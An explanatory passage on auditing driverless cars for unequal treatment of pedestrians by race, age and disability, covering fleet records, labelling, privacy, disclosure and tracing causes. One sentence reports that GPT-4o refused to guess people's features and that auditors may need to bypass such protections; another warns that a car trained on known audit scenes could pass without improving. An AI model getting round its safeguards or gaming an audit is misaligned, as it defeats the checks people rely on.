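Fleet records show how cars treat real pedestrians, including people and situations that testers didn't think to simulate. They can also provide large samples. If each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California included one encounter at a kerb, and one in a thousand of those encounters involved a wheelchair user, the fleet would meet 1,500 wheelchair users in about a month.

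But the groups in these records don't encounter the car under the same conditions. If Black pedestrians cross more often on fast roads, a car that yields less on fast roads will appear to discriminate by skin colour. Analysts should therefore compare only similar encounters, as engineers should when they reweight recordings. Adjusting for neighbourhood alone can correct the comparison, but it can also hide a real problem, because neighbourhood may be the proxy through which the car treats people differently.

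The records also have to include people who never stepped out, such as those who have learned to wait for a clear road. Analysts should count everyone who appears to be waiting to cross, then check whether their software recognises the intention to cross as well in wheelchair users as in other pedestrians.

The fleet's records are best for finding a gap in treatment, and paired tests are best for finding its cause. For example, if the fleet yields less often to people with walking frames, testers can recreate those encounters with and without the frame.

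### Labelling people to test them fairly

The studies and the fleet records can be used to detect unequal treatment only if someone knows which group each person belongs to. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, describe missing labels as a key obstacle to testing face detectors for bias, and they labelled perceived ethnicity and sex by hand in 16,256 images. Doing the same with a robotaxi's recordings would create a record of where people of each ethnicity walk, and few of those people would have agreed to it.

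Perceived labels can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues found that even the same person labelled small images inconsistently, so they kept only larger ones and required two of three workers to agree. This improved the labels, but the size limit excluded distant pedestrians, who are harder to detect. For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022), one researcher judged by eye who looked 50 or older. Li and colleagues didn't label disability, because vehicle-mounted cameras rarely show it clearly enough.

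Random labelling errors make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and labellers put 10% of each into the other, a true gap of two points appears as 1.6. The test would then need about 2,350 people per group instead of 1,500.

The best source of labels is paid volunteers who describe themselves and agree to the test. This works well on a test track and is the only reliable way to include disabilities that a camera can't see. Simulated pedestrians raise no privacy concerns, but they may not look like real people. For fleet records, a small team could label a random sample, keep a few measurements from each image and delete the image. The team should keep the labels away from the engineers who train the driving model, or the model could learn to use them.

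Some researchers already limit the intrusion when collecting images. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, blurred the faces in 467 wheelchair images and reserved the images for evaluation. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier set of more than 17,000 images that uses depth data to protect privacy and includes people with crutches and walking frames. But that set contains only indoor scenes, such as hospitals, so researchers can't use it to test how well a car detects a wheelchair user on a wet street.

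Safeguards against profiling can interfere with audits. FairYield's image test excluded GPT-4o because the model refused to guess people's features, and Yoldas and colleagues suggest that auditors may need to bypass such protections. Auditors could avoid this by supplying labels from consenting volunteers, because the model would then only have to decide whether to stop.

### Who should see the results

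Manufacturers have reasons to keep an unfavourable audit private, and outsiders can't easily repeat it. King's College London reports in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* that Li and colleagues want manufacturers to be more open about how they train their detection models and how well those models perform. Zhang also wants regulation that makes it possible to measure fairness objectively.

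Engineers need the details of each failure, including the recordings, so they can fix it. Regulators and independent auditors need the same details, along with the table of expected differences and proof that the testers wrote it before the tests began. The public needs each group's detection distances and yield rates, with the sample sizes and confidence intervals. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal the software's design or anyone's identity, as long as very small groups don't appear separately.

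The auditor should keep some scenes secret from the manufacturer. If engineers can train the car on the exact scenes in the audit, it may learn to treat those simulated pedestrians equally without improving on the road. The manufacturer should repeat the audit after each major software update.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

Once testers find a gap in how a car treats different groups, they need to know which part of the software caused it. The car may yield less often to one group because it detects its members late, relies on a proxy for group membership, or uses a weight that ranks people, and each cause leaves different evidence.

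| Cause | What the testers see | How they can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | The car first detects the person at a shorter distance and then brakes harder, often more so at night | Give the planner the person's true position and see whether the gap disappears |
| Proxy | The car detects both people equally early, but its behaviour follows clothing, gait or neighbourhood | Swap the clothing or location and keep the person's group the same |
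| A weight that ranks people | Danger shifts to one person when the car can't protect both | Swap the two people's places and keep their movement and injury risk equal |

Extra caution can conceal late detection. A car might stop for 99% of both children and adults, but only by braking much harder for the children it detected late. On a road slippery with rain, it could fail to stop for those children in time. Testers should therefore examine detection distance and braking even when yield rates are equal.

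In a system with separate modules, testers can look for the source of a gap in treatment between groups by replacing one module's output at a time. They first give the software everyone's true position. If the gap remains, they also give it everyone's true movement over the next few seconds. If that removes the gap, the software was predicting one group's movement badly, perhaps because its training data included too few wheelchair users. If the gap still remains, the fault is probably in the planner. A model that turns video directly into a path may not allow these replacements, in which case testers have to change the camera images instead.

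Suppose a car yields less often to a Black man in a hooded top than to a white man in a suit. Testers can check whether the car is using clothing as a proxy for race by running all four combinations of man and clothing. If the car yields less to whoever wears the hooded top, it is using the clothing. It may then treat racial groups differently wherever they dress differently, even though a test that changed only skin colour would find no difference.

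Testers can use simulation to measure how much weight a planner gives to different people's injuries, even if no such weight is written in the code. They put a child on one path and an adult on the other, give both the same risk of injury if hit, and set the chance of hitting the child at 10%. They then raise the chance of hitting the adult from zero. A planner that minimises expected harm and counts both people equally will start steering towards the child once the adult's chance passes 10%. If it switches only at 20%, it is giving the child's injury twice the weight. Repeating the test with an executive and a homeless person would show whether the planner weights their injuries differently too.

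Each cause needs a different repair. A car that detects children too late may need better sensors or training images, and reducing a weight in the planner won't help it. Retraining can also help people outside the group it targets. When Wilson and colleagues made errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much in training, scores at the strict minimum rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. After any repair, testers should rerun every test in the table on new scenes, in case the repair has also removed some legitimate caution.
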